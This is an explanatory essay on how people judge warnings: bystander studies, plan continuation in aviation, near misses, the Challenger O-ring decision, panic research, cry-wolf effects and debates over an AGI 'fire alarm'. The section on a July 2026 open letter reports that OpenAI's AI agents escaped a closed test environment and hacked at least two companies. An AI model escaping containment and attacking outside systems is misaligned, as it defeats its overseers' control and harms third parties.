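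Later experiments found a similar effect. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (2016), a fire alarm went off at Brown University while participants were matching pictures on a screen. Going by the published odds, 17 of 25 people left the real laboratory when they were alone, but only 3 of 25 left when a companion, secretly working for the experimenters, ignored the alarm. When the companion walked out, 23 of 25 left. The passive companion had a weaker effect in a virtual-reality copy of the room. *Impact of Negative Emotion and Social Influence on Pre-Evacuation Decision-Making* (2025) also compared passive and active companions, but had too few participants (22) to measure the difference well.

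Outside the laboratory, groups often do better. The Australian Psychological Society describes a study of real public conflicts in which each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would step in by about 10 per cent. Stalder, who re-examined earlier experiments on helping, explains how a group can be more likely to help even if each person in it is more hesitant. Suppose someone alone would help 75 per cent of the time, and each of five people in a group only 40 per cent. If the five decide independently, at least one will help 92 per cent of the time. Stalder found that victims were more likely to get help from a group than from one person when the bystanders could not communicate freely. In the smoky room, the students could see one another's calm faces, and groups did worse than one person alone.

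A calm companion can be evidence of safety. Suppose someone judging alone would get up 75 per cent of the time if the smoke came from a fire and 25 per cent of the time if it was only steam. If two companions have each thought about it and stayed seated, the likelihood ratio is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, which lowers a 10 per cent chance of fire to about 1 per cent. But if they are sitting still because they are waiting for someone else to move, their calm is almost no evidence about the smoke, and the chance remains 10 per cent. Carrying on with the questionnaire would have been reasonable if one of them knew the building and had seen the vent give off steam before. Otherwise, even a 1 per cent chance of fire was reason enough to spend a minute telling someone.

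### Does a fire alarm make it acceptable to leave?

Yudkowsky used this experiment in a 2017 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at nearly any mental task. He pointed out that smoke from under a door is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm, because most alarms are false. Yet people who hesitate over smoke leave readily when an alarm rings. In his view, the alarm works by creating common knowledge that it is now acceptable to leave, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that everyone else knows it. He thought people had stayed in their seats because they feared looking foolish, although they experienced this fear as uncertainty about the fire.

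He argued that no event short of AGI itself will do the same for AI. When a computer program beat a champion at the board game Go, for example, people could conclude either that AI had advanced a long way or that Go was easier than they had thought. We also can't rely on experts to sense that a breakthrough is close. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

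Yudkowsky accepted that people also say "fifty years" when the event is fifty years away. If experts are about equally likely to say it whether the event is near or far, the statement has a likelihood ratio near 1. It is then no reason for reassurance, but past cases where it proved wrong are not evidence that AGI is near either. He offered a better test for people who say they are too uncertain to act, which asks them to imagine that everyone agreed on a 50 per cent chance of AGI within some number of years and on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty about when AGI will arrive was not what held them back.

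Grace (2021) replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms*, first disagreeing about what alarms do. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, and the participant, surrounded by calm actors, still stayed. She also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in which all ten victims died in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals, though she is unsure how much this explains the deaths. The Brown University experiment supports her, since an alarm got only 3 of 25 people to act when they were with one calm companion.

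Grace thinks that when alarms get people out, they mostly work in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, and they let a nervous person justify leaving without citing his own fear. In schools and offices, an alarm also means that someone in authority has ordered everyone to leave. That rule was written months earlier, when there was no danger, so writing it did not make anyone look frightened. Each of these functions can work a little or a lot, and people have to build them, so on this view AI has no fire alarm partly because nobody has made one.

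The two also differ about what happens without an alarm. Yudkowsky expected people to stay about as doubtful as before until very near the end. Grace expects concern to rise step by step. For example, one person asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each person who risks seeming afraid makes it easier for the next. Her examples include the ozone layer and the early experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, where a few worried scientists eventually persuaded many others to take precautions, although no single event settled the question. Because people listened to the worried scientists in these cases, we would also need to count the dangers for which the process stalled to know how well it works.

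Grace doubts that the group is always the one making the mistake. There was no fire in the smoky room, so the experiment can't show whether groups react too little or people on their own react too much. Embarrassment may sometimes help by restraining people who panic easily. Grace still believes that shame about fear makes people less careful than they should be, and she recommends that people correct for it in their own judgement and make it easier for others to speak up. She rejects the idea that the lack of an alarm is itself a reason to act.

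On the evidence available in 2017, it was reasonable to carry on building AI systems but harder to justify doing no preparatory work. Halting AI research would have been expensive, and the systems of the time could do little harm. Yudkowsky was asking for early research on how to make AI do what people intend. That research was cheap, and the cost-loss rule allows cheap precautions even when the probability of harm is low.

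### The open letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, nine years after Yudkowsky's essay, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories were concerned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace this development. The Decoder points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

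One week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The breach was a good candidate for a warning that would prompt people to act.

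The open letter from frontier lab employees did not produce the agreement that Yudkowsky thought an alarm would need. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a count that put signatories at 9.8 per cent of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google's AI divisions, or about 4 per cent overall. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn, and we can't assume that the other 96 per cent disagreed, because many had only a day to sign. The wording was also cautious. The opening line says only that a better future "is not guaranteed", which Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, criticised as far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, they would close it at once.

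Other details fit Grace's account better. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and a junior researcher risks less embarrassment by agreeing with them. The number of signatories reached 1,224 by the next day and, according to Willison (2026), 1,324 by 2 August. They asked only for the ability to slow down, so people who were not ready to say that the time had come could still join, much as someone in a smoky room might first ask what the smell is. In September, lawmakers behind three state AI laws went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called the behaviour of recent AI systems a "warning shot" and urged the companies to coordinate their pace.

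On balance, the letter is modest evidence for Grace's view of how concern spreads. It does not refute Yudkowsky, who allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI arrived, and nobody knows whether 2026 is that close to AGI.

Fear of looking foolish also can't explain all the earlier silence. A first-day copy of the list in GitHub user akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 267 anonymous signatories, some of whom may have worried about their jobs. An earlier group of AI employees said confidentiality agreements had kept them quiet and asked for protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

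"Pacing the Frontier" names another obstacle, the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Common knowledge of the danger would not remove this pressure. Someone in a smoky room gains nothing by staying after the others leave, but an AI company that continues after its rivals stop gains customers. Suppose that stopping alone would remove only 1 per cent of the danger that a joint stop would remove, because rivals would continue. If the company would lose as much either way, the catastrophe has to be 100 times as probable to justify stopping alone as to justify a joint stop. A company can therefore believe the warning, know that its rivals believe it too, and still have a reason to continue, which is a better argument for building ways to stop together than for ignoring the danger.

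### Pressing on to the destination

A crew can also carry on because it already has a plan. Plan continuation error is the aviation term for keeping to the original plan after conditions have changed enough to call for another. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew had played a part, and found errors in tactical decisions in 25 of them. The NASA psychologist Judith Orasanu and her colleagues studied those errors and found that crews had most commonly continued despite signs that another course would be safer. More than half of the accident flights had been running late, compared with at most about a third of ordinary flights.

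American Airlines Flight 1420 left Dallas for Little Rock on the night of 1 June 1999, more than two hours late. Thunderstorms were approaching Little Rock, and the crew hoped to land before the storms arrived. When the wind shifted, the pilots changed to a runway that would let them land into it. When the visibility fell, they checked the minimum for that runway and found the visibility was still above it. It later dropped below the minimum, but by then they were on the final approach, where the rules allowed a crew to continue. They landed in the storm without arming the spoilers, the wing panels that help a plane to brake, and ran off the end of the runway. The captain and ten passengers died.

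Each of those steps had a reason, and each report was only somewhat worse than the one before. An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead a crew. Suppose a normal landing has a 1 in 10 million chance of a disaster that would cost $500 million, and diverting to another airport costs $50,000. The action threshold is then 1 in 10,000. If every new weather report doubles the danger, the crew should carry on after nine reports, when the chance is about 1 in 20,000, and divert after the tenth. But the tenth report doubles the danger just as the ninth did, so a crew that asks only whether things have become much worse since the last report may never divert. The crew needs to compare the present danger with the threshold.

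An experiment by Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) suggests that pilots fly on into bad weather more because they misread the situation than because they have come too far to turn back, which is the reason people often give. Pilots flew a simulated cross-country trip on which the weather deteriorated either early or late. Those who met bad weather early flew further into it before diverting, and they also judged the weather to be better than it was. If the time already invested were the main reason for continuing, the pilots who met bad weather late should have flown further into it.

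Seeing other crews get through safely can encourage pilots to carry on past a warning. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) compared flight paths with weather radar around Dallas–Fort Worth airport and found that pilots were more likely to fly through a storm when they were close to the airport, late, flying after dark or following another aircraft. The safe passage of the plane ahead is useful evidence if the storm is steady, but a thunderstorm can change within minutes. In *The Limits of Expertise* (2007), Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos examined 19 airline accidents and argued that other skilled crews in the same position could easily have made the same choices.

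Flight 1420's crew had good reason to set out for Little Rock and begin the approach, since there was still a gap in the weather and they could turn away later. By the last few minutes, they no longer had good reason to continue. The crosswind was above the airline's limit, the storm had reached the airport, and climbing away would only have used fuel and added to the delay. Crews find it hard to judge when to abandon a landing at the end of a long day, which is one reason airlines set go-around rules in advance.

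### A few uneventful trials

A pilot can learn about the risk of storms by flying through ten of them without trouble or by reading the accident statistics. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) compares these two ways of learning. In one problem, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, because it loses 3.2 points on average.

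Half of the participants read a description of the two options. The others saw only two buttons and could press each as often as they liked, at no cost, to see a sample outcome before making one choice that counted. Of those who read the description, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who learned by pressing the buttons.

The simplest explanation is that people had not pressed the buttons often enough. They typically made about 15 draws, seven or eight for each button. The chance of seeing no loss in seven draws from the gamble is 0.9^7, or 48 per cent. Those who saw none could not know that a loss was possible or that it would be 32 points, so they knew neither p nor L in the cost-loss rule. Recent draws also influenced people more than earlier ones, so even someone who had seen the loss could give it too little weight.

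Researchers dispute how much of the difference comes from small samples. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that small samples explain nearly all of it. In a later review of many such experiments, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) found an average difference of about 10 percentage points, and about 20 when one option was certain. A smaller difference remained when people saw representative samples. The dispute matters less for real disasters, because hardly anyone has a large enough sample. If the volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each month, someone who has lived in the town below it for thirty years has a 70 per cent chance of never having seen an eruption.

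Relying on experience is reasonable when there is a lot of it, conditions have stayed the same and the losses are small enough to survive. A shopkeeper who has cashed thousands of cheques knows more about bad cheques than she could learn from a leaflet. But someone who has seen seven harmless draws should still allow for a loss on the eighth, which has a 1/9 chance under Laplace's rule.

### How near misses reassure

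A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that near misses often reassure people, even though they show how a catastrophe could happen.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) asked people to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and survived a fault by luck in the third. People judged the lucky manager almost as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

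In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm. If the storm was severe, driving through it carried a 40 per cent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Among participants who were also told that the rover had driven through such weather before without damage, 75 per cent chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of those who weren't told this. Dillon and Tinsley think the near misses made the same stated risk feel less dangerous.

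The earlier drives were only weak evidence of safety. Suppose the rover had survived three storms, and the engineers' estimate of a 40 per cent chance of losing it was worth as much as ten earlier trials. The formula for combining a general rate with a few cases gives (0 + 10 × 0.4) / (3 + 10), or about a 31 per cent chance of loss. Driving would be reasonable if that risk was acceptable and a 40 per cent risk was not. A difference that small can hardly explain a change from 13 to 75 per cent.

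A near miss can also be evidence of danger. Suppose an engine seal has either a sound design or a weak one. A sound seal shows burn marks on 2 per cent of flights and never fails. A weak seal burns on 30 per cent of flights and fails completely on a tenth of those. The probability that a flight returns safely with burn marks is therefore 2 per cent with the sound design and 27 per cent with the weak one. Such a flight is evidence that the design is weak, with a likelihood ratio of 13.5. Anyone who records the flight only as a success loses nearly all of this information.

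What people notice about a near miss affects what they learn from it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguished near misses that look like disasters that did not happen from those that look like disasters that almost happened. In one of their hurricane scenarios, a house had escaped damage in earlier storms. People told only this were less inclined to protect the house against the next storm, but people also told that a tree had fallen and just missed something valuable were more inclined to protect it.

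### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The burning seal resembles a real one on the space shuttle. Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed every joint against the hot gas inside. The engineers had designed the joints so that the gas would never damage the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, they found that the gas had burned away part of one ring.

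The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced what happened next in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, investigated the damage. Tests suggested that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and a second ring sat behind the first, so the engineers concluded that the risk was acceptable. When damage appeared again, they compared it with the earlier damage and the tests, and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the original design or standard as normal.

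Vaughan found that NASA managers had mostly followed the rules before the Challenger disaster, although many accounts blamed them for knowingly breaking rules to keep to the launch schedule. They reported the O-ring damage at flight reviews and gave technical reasons for accepting it. In her account, schedule pressure mattered because it shaped which risks people regarded as normal. This makes the case more worrying, since an organisation can't prevent such a mistake just by employing people who follow procedures.

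Continuing to fly the shuttle after the first damaged ring was defensible, because the engineers had found a large margin in their tests and had a second ring as a backup. The case for flying was much weaker by the middle of 1985. On a flight that April, gas had burned through the first ring in one of the nozzle joints and damaged the second, so the backup was no longer reliable. In July Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that a failure could kill people. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but by the rule of three, that record excluded only risks above about 12 per cent a flight.

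Forecasters expected the temperature to fall well below freezing the night before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986. That evening, Thiokol's engineers told NASA staff by teleconference that they feared the cold rubber rings would seal the joints too slowly. They recommended waiting until the joints were at least 12°C (53°F), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, which had also had the worst leakage of soot past the first ring. NASA's managers objected that a joint had also leaked on a flight at 24°C, so temperature did not seem to explain the problem.

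The discussion focused on flights with damage and left out most flights without it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident examined both groups together.

| Temperature of the joints | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 17°C or below | 4 | 0 |
| 19°C or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The evidence is a little weaker than that, because the dividing line between cold and warmer flights was chosen after seeing the data. It was still strong, but people could recognise it only if they also saw the undamaged flights. Leaving those flights out made a real danger look like chance, whereas leaving out the dams that survived had made a common sign look more dangerous than it was.

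Thiokol's staff then asked for a few minutes to talk privately. A senior manager told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, again argued against launching, but the four managers decided without them and told NASA that Thiokol now supported the launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Listeners in Alabama and Florida did not know that the engineers in Utah still objected, so they may have taken the silence for agreement. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

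NASA normally expected a contractor to show that a launch was safe. Boisjoly later said that on the evening before Challenger's launch, the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe. They could not do so because the shuttle had never flown in such cold, but that lack of experience was itself a reason to wait. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated from the earlier flights that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was about 13 per cent at the launch temperature of just below freezing, and about 2 per cent at 16°C. The 13 per cent is uncertain because they were extrapolating far below the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. A replacement shuttle cost about 1.7 billion dollars, so even without counting the astronauts' lives, waiting for a warmer day would have avoided an expected loss of about 190 million dollars. If waiting had reduced the risk by only a tenth as much,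 a delay would still have been worth up to 19 million dollars.

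## How can a real warning be told from panic, and what do false alarms cost?

Researchers have studied how people behave in disasters since the Second World War, and they have found much less panic than is expected by officials who play down dangers or by people who ignore warnings. The officials often say they want to prevent panic, and the people who ignore warnings often say that everyone else is panicking.

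### What panic is and how often it happens

*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) describes two common uses of the word "panic." The older use means extreme fear without a real cause. The other means flight in which people drop even their strongest obligations, as when parents abandon small children to save themselves. Running away in terror isn't enough to count as panic. The people who ran from the falling World Trade Center towers in 2001 were terrified, but running was sensible.

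Panic also differs from haste and error. The people who fled La Soufrière after the explosion of July 1976 had good reason to be afraid. The mistaken report of volcanic glass there came from hasty work, and the observatory staff could have made the same mistake without feeling afraid.

The best-known example of mass panic is the 1938 American radio play about an invasion from Mars, which supposedly sent listeners fleeing from their homes. Quarantelli points out that even the study that made the panic famous found that only 12 per cent of the audience believed the story at all. The accounts of flight came from newspapers. A Swedish station later broadcast a fictitious report of a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1 per cent had done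 anything about it, and nobody had fled.

People also tend not to panic when the danger is real. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, describes the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the main room when staff told them to leave, and most lined up calmly at the two side exits. Some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables once the smoke and flames came in, but they did not attack the people in front of them. Clarke thinks more would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner. He also read the testimony of survivors from Flight 1420, the airliner that ran off the runway at Little Rock. Passengers stood in single file in a cabin so smoky they could barely see, and several men pulled an exit further open and let others out first.

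Quarantelli told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies by his research centre had found only a few marginal cases of anything resembling panic. Mawson (2005) likewise concludes that mutual aid is the more common response to danger. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually panic only when they believe all of these things at once: that they are about to be trapped, that the ways out are closing, that flight is the only way to survive and that nobody can help them. Miners in a collapsed shaft tend not to panic, because they see no way out to run for.

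### What this research leaves out

Clarke admits that nobody has surveyed disasters as a whole, so there is no statistical estimate of how rare panic is. In a later paper, *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (2003), he limits the claim that panic is rare to "at least in the United States". Much of the evidence also comes from survivors, who may not want to admit pushing past someone. Most floods and earthquakes don't trap people behind closing exits, so even hundreds of them can't show how people behave when trapped.

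The definition also explains some of panic's rarity. If flight counts as panic only when it is senseless, a researcher who finds a good reason for it won't classify it as panic. Quarantelli himself came to doubt that the word was useful in science.

The research mostly concerns people in physical danger for minutes or hours, so it offers little evidence on whether a public or a government will overreact to a threat over several weeks. Clarke accepts that this happens, citing scares about witches and drugs, and the powdered milk that people mistook for anthrax in 2001. Quarantelli leaves out financial panics, where a frightened person can be acting sensibly. If other customers are emptying a bank, withdrawing your money is reasonable even if you think the bank was sound that morning.

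### Officials who expect panic

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the company's representatives did not tell the public or even government officials how serious the situation was, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". *Fear of Fear* (2003) uses the term "panic panic" for officials who wrongly think the public is about to panic and then manage the crisis badly. A note added in January 2005 claims that, before the Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 200,000 people the previous month, officials and experts who knew a tsunami might be coming gave no warning because they were afraid of causing panic.

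Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, distinguish between leaders who fear panic, leaders who cause it and leaders who panic themselves. They draw on many examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks, but call their argument "evocative, not definitive". Nobody has counted how often officials withhold warnings because they fear panic, or how often they have a better reason. An official who waits an hour to check an instrument may be trying to avoid an error, and may say only afterwards that he was preventing panic.

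The research on panic still gives officials a reason to share bad news early. If warnings rarely cause panic, the main danger of issuing one is that it may be wrong.

### February 2020

The first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic show how hard it can be to tell a sound warning from an overreaction. On 6 February 2020 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that China had 24,324 confirmed cases and that hospitals in Wuhan could test only the sickest patients. On 24 February the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm wrote, in a passage quoted by CIDRAP (2020), that the virus seemed to spread through the air like influenza. Unlike SARS or Ebola, it could spread before people felt ill. By the end of the month, there were about 88,000 known cases and 3,000 deaths.

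Many commentators worried more about the public's reaction to the coronavirus than about the virus itself. Spiked's *Coronavirus and the madness of elites*, published on 2 March 2020, approvingly cited a *Spectator* writer who called hysteria the most dangerous thing about the virus. The economics editor of *The Times* had also said that people should fear panic more than the virus. The Spiked article attributed the panic to investors and governments, not to ordinary people. By then the American stock market had fallen about 13 per cent from its peak, and it would eventually fall 32 per cent, so the investors who had already sold were not obviously irrational.

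Jacob Falkovich took the opposite side in *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), a post on his blog Putanumonit. He addressed readers who would stay in a smoke-filled room until someone else got up, and offered to be that person. He had made modest preparations himself, selling some shares, buying a month of necessities and holding off on booking flights for an April trip.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, looked back on these weeks in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). He thought that predicting the pandemic in mid-February had been very hard. On 20 February, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave only a 3 per cent chance that there would be at least 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. He thought the press and the experts went wrong by treating "probably not a disaster" as a reason to do nothing, when even a 10 per cent chance of a disaster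 on that scale would have justified precautions and prominent news coverage.

Alexander had noticed the same mistake in a survey about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Members of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid to be frozen, gave it a 12 per cent chance of working. People with no interest in cryonics gave it 15 per cent. The two groups gave similar odds, but only the first asked whether a chance of that size was worth the price. A journalist at UnHerd wrote that the essay had made him think about his own work, and compared the mistake to playing Russian roulette because you have an 83 per cent chance of surviving.

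The cost-loss rule supports Alexander on cheap precautions. Suppose that storing a month of food costs a family 30 dollars in trouble and waste, since they will eat most of it anyway, and that having it in a pandemic would be worth 600 dollars to them. They should store it if the chance of a pandemic is above 5 per cent. In late February, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that the virus would spread to billions of people at 19 per cent. An 800-dollar generator would have been a much worse purchase. With a 19 per cent chance of a pandemic, and a 1 per cent chance that a pandemic would cut off the power, the generator would have to be worth more than 400,000 dollars to the family in a blackout. In Slate Star Codex's *Coronavirus* (2020), published on 2 March, Alexander recommended storing food but thought people probably wouldn't need stored water or a generator, because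 water and power had kept running in Wuhan.

His argument is weaker for expensive measures. He wrote that quarantines and social distancing would be worthwhile if they had a 10 or 20 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe. That condition is stricter than a 10 or 20 per cent chance that a catastrophe is coming. If a pandemic has a 20 per cent chance of happening and closing schools and theatres would stop it one time in four, the closures have a 5 per cent chance of averting it. With millions of lives at stake, 5 per cent might still be enough, but someone would have had to estimate how well the closures worked and what they cost.

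### Wise or lucky?

People who were alarmed early about Covid-19 look wiser now than they would if the virus had died out in March. When Falkovich's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, one critic pointed out in the comments that early estimates of death rates are usually too high, because doctors notice seriously ill patients first. If ten people are in hospital with a new disease and five die, the death rate looks like 50 per cent, even if thousands of others had only a cough. The early figures for swine flu in 2009 had been far too high for this reason. Another commenter replied that the latest estimates for Covid-19 already allowed for mild cases, and that hospitals in Wuhan had run out of room although only about 5 per cent of the city had caught the virus.

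The first commenter had a good reason to lower the estimated death rate, but not to dismiss the danger. If two billion people caught the virus and only one in 500 died, that would still be four million deaths.

Two years later, a reviewer on the forum questioned how early Falkovich's essay had been, after looking through the *New York Times* coverage from February 2020. On 2 February the *Times* had reported that the outbreak looked increasingly like a pandemic, though it had also published an opinion piece telling readers to trust the experts rather than try to think more carefully. By the week of the essay, many *Times* articles took a pandemic for granted. The reviewer concluded that Falkovich had been about as early as the *Times*, but gave him credit for selling a tenth of his shares on 17 February.

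Not all of the press had been dismissive, either. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* honours the health news site STAT for coverage that began on 4 January. Alexander took his worst examples from a list meant to show how badly the press had done. That list can't show how common the mistake was, just as records of burst dams can't show how often seepage leads to failure.

Being right to warn early about Covid-19 in 2020 also doesn't show that someone can tell dangerous outbreaks from harmless ones. A person who warns about every new disease would have warned about Covid-19, and so would a person who warns about every dangerous disease but only one in five harmless ones. That warning therefore gives no reason to trust one over the other, but how they behave in harmless outbreaks would. The second person has about a 41 per cent chance of staying silent through four harmless outbreaks in a row,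 while the first would warn about all four.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci urged people to prepare for Covid-19 in February 2020. She had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, when there turned out to be only about 30,000 cases. Alexander doesn't think she is better than others at predicting epidemics, but he admires her for taking a danger seriously before anyone can prove it. Piper had written that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely, but still advised people to buy supplies. If a precaution is worth taking when the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, someone whose warnings come true half the time may be giving too few of them.

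### Telling a warning from contagion

Alarm can spread without any new evidence, as it did among the Swedish media after the fictitious nuclear accident, so it helps to trace a warning back to its sources and check whether they are independent. In February 2020 China's COVID-19 figures could have been too high or too low, but other countries had outbreaks too. Japanese officials had tested most of the 3,700 people on a quarantined cruise ship and found about 700 infected, a count that did not depend on Chinese reporting.

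A sound warning also explains how the harm would happen. People with SARS spread it mainly after becoming seriously ill, so hospitals could isolate them in time. If people could spread the new virus before they had symptoms, isolating the sick would miss many of them. Readers could check that claim, but they could do little with a statement that the situation was frightening.

The explanation behind a warning should lead to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If Covid cases double every five days, ten become 640 in a month and about 41,000 in two. Alexander remembers people saying in early 2020 that there was no reason to panic because the United States had only ten cases. Someone who warned of this growth would have had to admit a mistake if the count had stayed at ten for several weeks, provided there was enough testing to find new cases. The United States did very little testing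 in February, so the low count was weak evidence of safety.

How people act on their own warning can also help distinguish it from panic. Falkovich sold only some of his shares and bought food that he could eat later, which fits a belief that a pandemic was possible but far from certain. Someone who gives a disaster a 20 per cent chance but behaves as if it were inevitable has stopped using the estimate. Those who do less than their warning implies may still be right, since people often fail to act on dangers they believe in, but the mismatch suggests that they haven't thought about the costs.

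Finally, the person giving the warning should be ready to withdraw it. On 13 January 2018, a mistaken alert told people across Hawaii that a missile was on its way. Officials knew within minutes that it was false, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, cites research showing that people looked for more information and watched what others were doing, that some felt fatalistic, and that some had lingering symptoms of traumatic stress. A faster correction would have spared them some of this distress.

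A warning about Ebola in 2014 could have passed all these tests, yet no pandemic followed. The tests can show that a warning deserves a serious probability, but not that it will come true. They also apply to the claim that panic was more dangerous than Covid. The people who made that claim seldom explained what the public might do that would be worse than a pandemic, or how anyone would know if they were wrong, and decades of disaster research gave them little support. Their concern about shortages was reasonable, since shoppers emptied the shelves of toilet paper in March 2020, partly because they expected others to.

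### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Even a well-founded warning can do harm if it turns out to be false, because people may ignore the next one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. Their bodies reacted less strongly to the second threat. People who respond to a false alarm can also feel foolish for having believed it, according to Mackie, who cites Breznitz.

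The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns tornadoes in the United States, where about three quarters of warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people where a larger share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. An increase in that share of one standard deviation, a measure of how much places typically differ, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. The study could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings, so it had to infer this from the casualties.

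Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people between 2008 and 2010, within a few weeks of 17 tornadoes or warnings. Those in counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. By the study's estimate, an increase of 10 percentage points in that share lowers the odds of taking any action by about 18 per cent. Yet respondents did not seem to know how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65 per cent gave their area a 1 or a 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People's beliefs about false alarms also did not predict whether they had acted.

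Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry wolf effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were even slightly more likely to say they would shelter.

In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Salting cost money, but leaving icy roads unsalted cost much more. The researchers varied how often a computer advised salting when no frost came. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast helped more. The Society for Risk Analysis considers this the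 study's most important practical finding in *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests*.

These results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, Trainor and colleagues asked what people had done in a recent storm, and other surveys ask what people usually do or would do. People may sincerely say that they would shelter and then not do it. The studies also covered different places. If false alarms are common in nearly every county of the Southeast, the false alarm rate varies little there, and a survey of the region may miss a real effect.

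The studies that found an effect have weaknesses too. Counties with many false alarms may also have more mobile homes or more tornadoes at night, and a statistical model can allow for such differences only if the researchers have measured them. Only 11 per cent of the people sampled by Trainor and colleagues took part, and they came from only 17 places, so an unusual county or two could have produced the result. It is also hard to see how false alarms would change the behaviour of people who had not noticed them. These people might copy neighbours who had noticed, but Trainor and colleagues did not test this.

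People also mean different things by "false alarm". When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define it, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35 per cent described an unjustified warning. Someone in the first group may see a tornado that missed the town by ten miles as a reason to shelter next time. Mackie reports that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false, but that warnings about hazards with many false alarms do prompt less action over time. A cry-wolf effect probably exists, but it is smaller and less reliable than many officials assume.

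### What lost trust does to the threshold

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds to the cost-loss rule the assumption that fewer people obey warnings when more of the warnings are false. The best threshold for issuing a warning is then higher than C / L.

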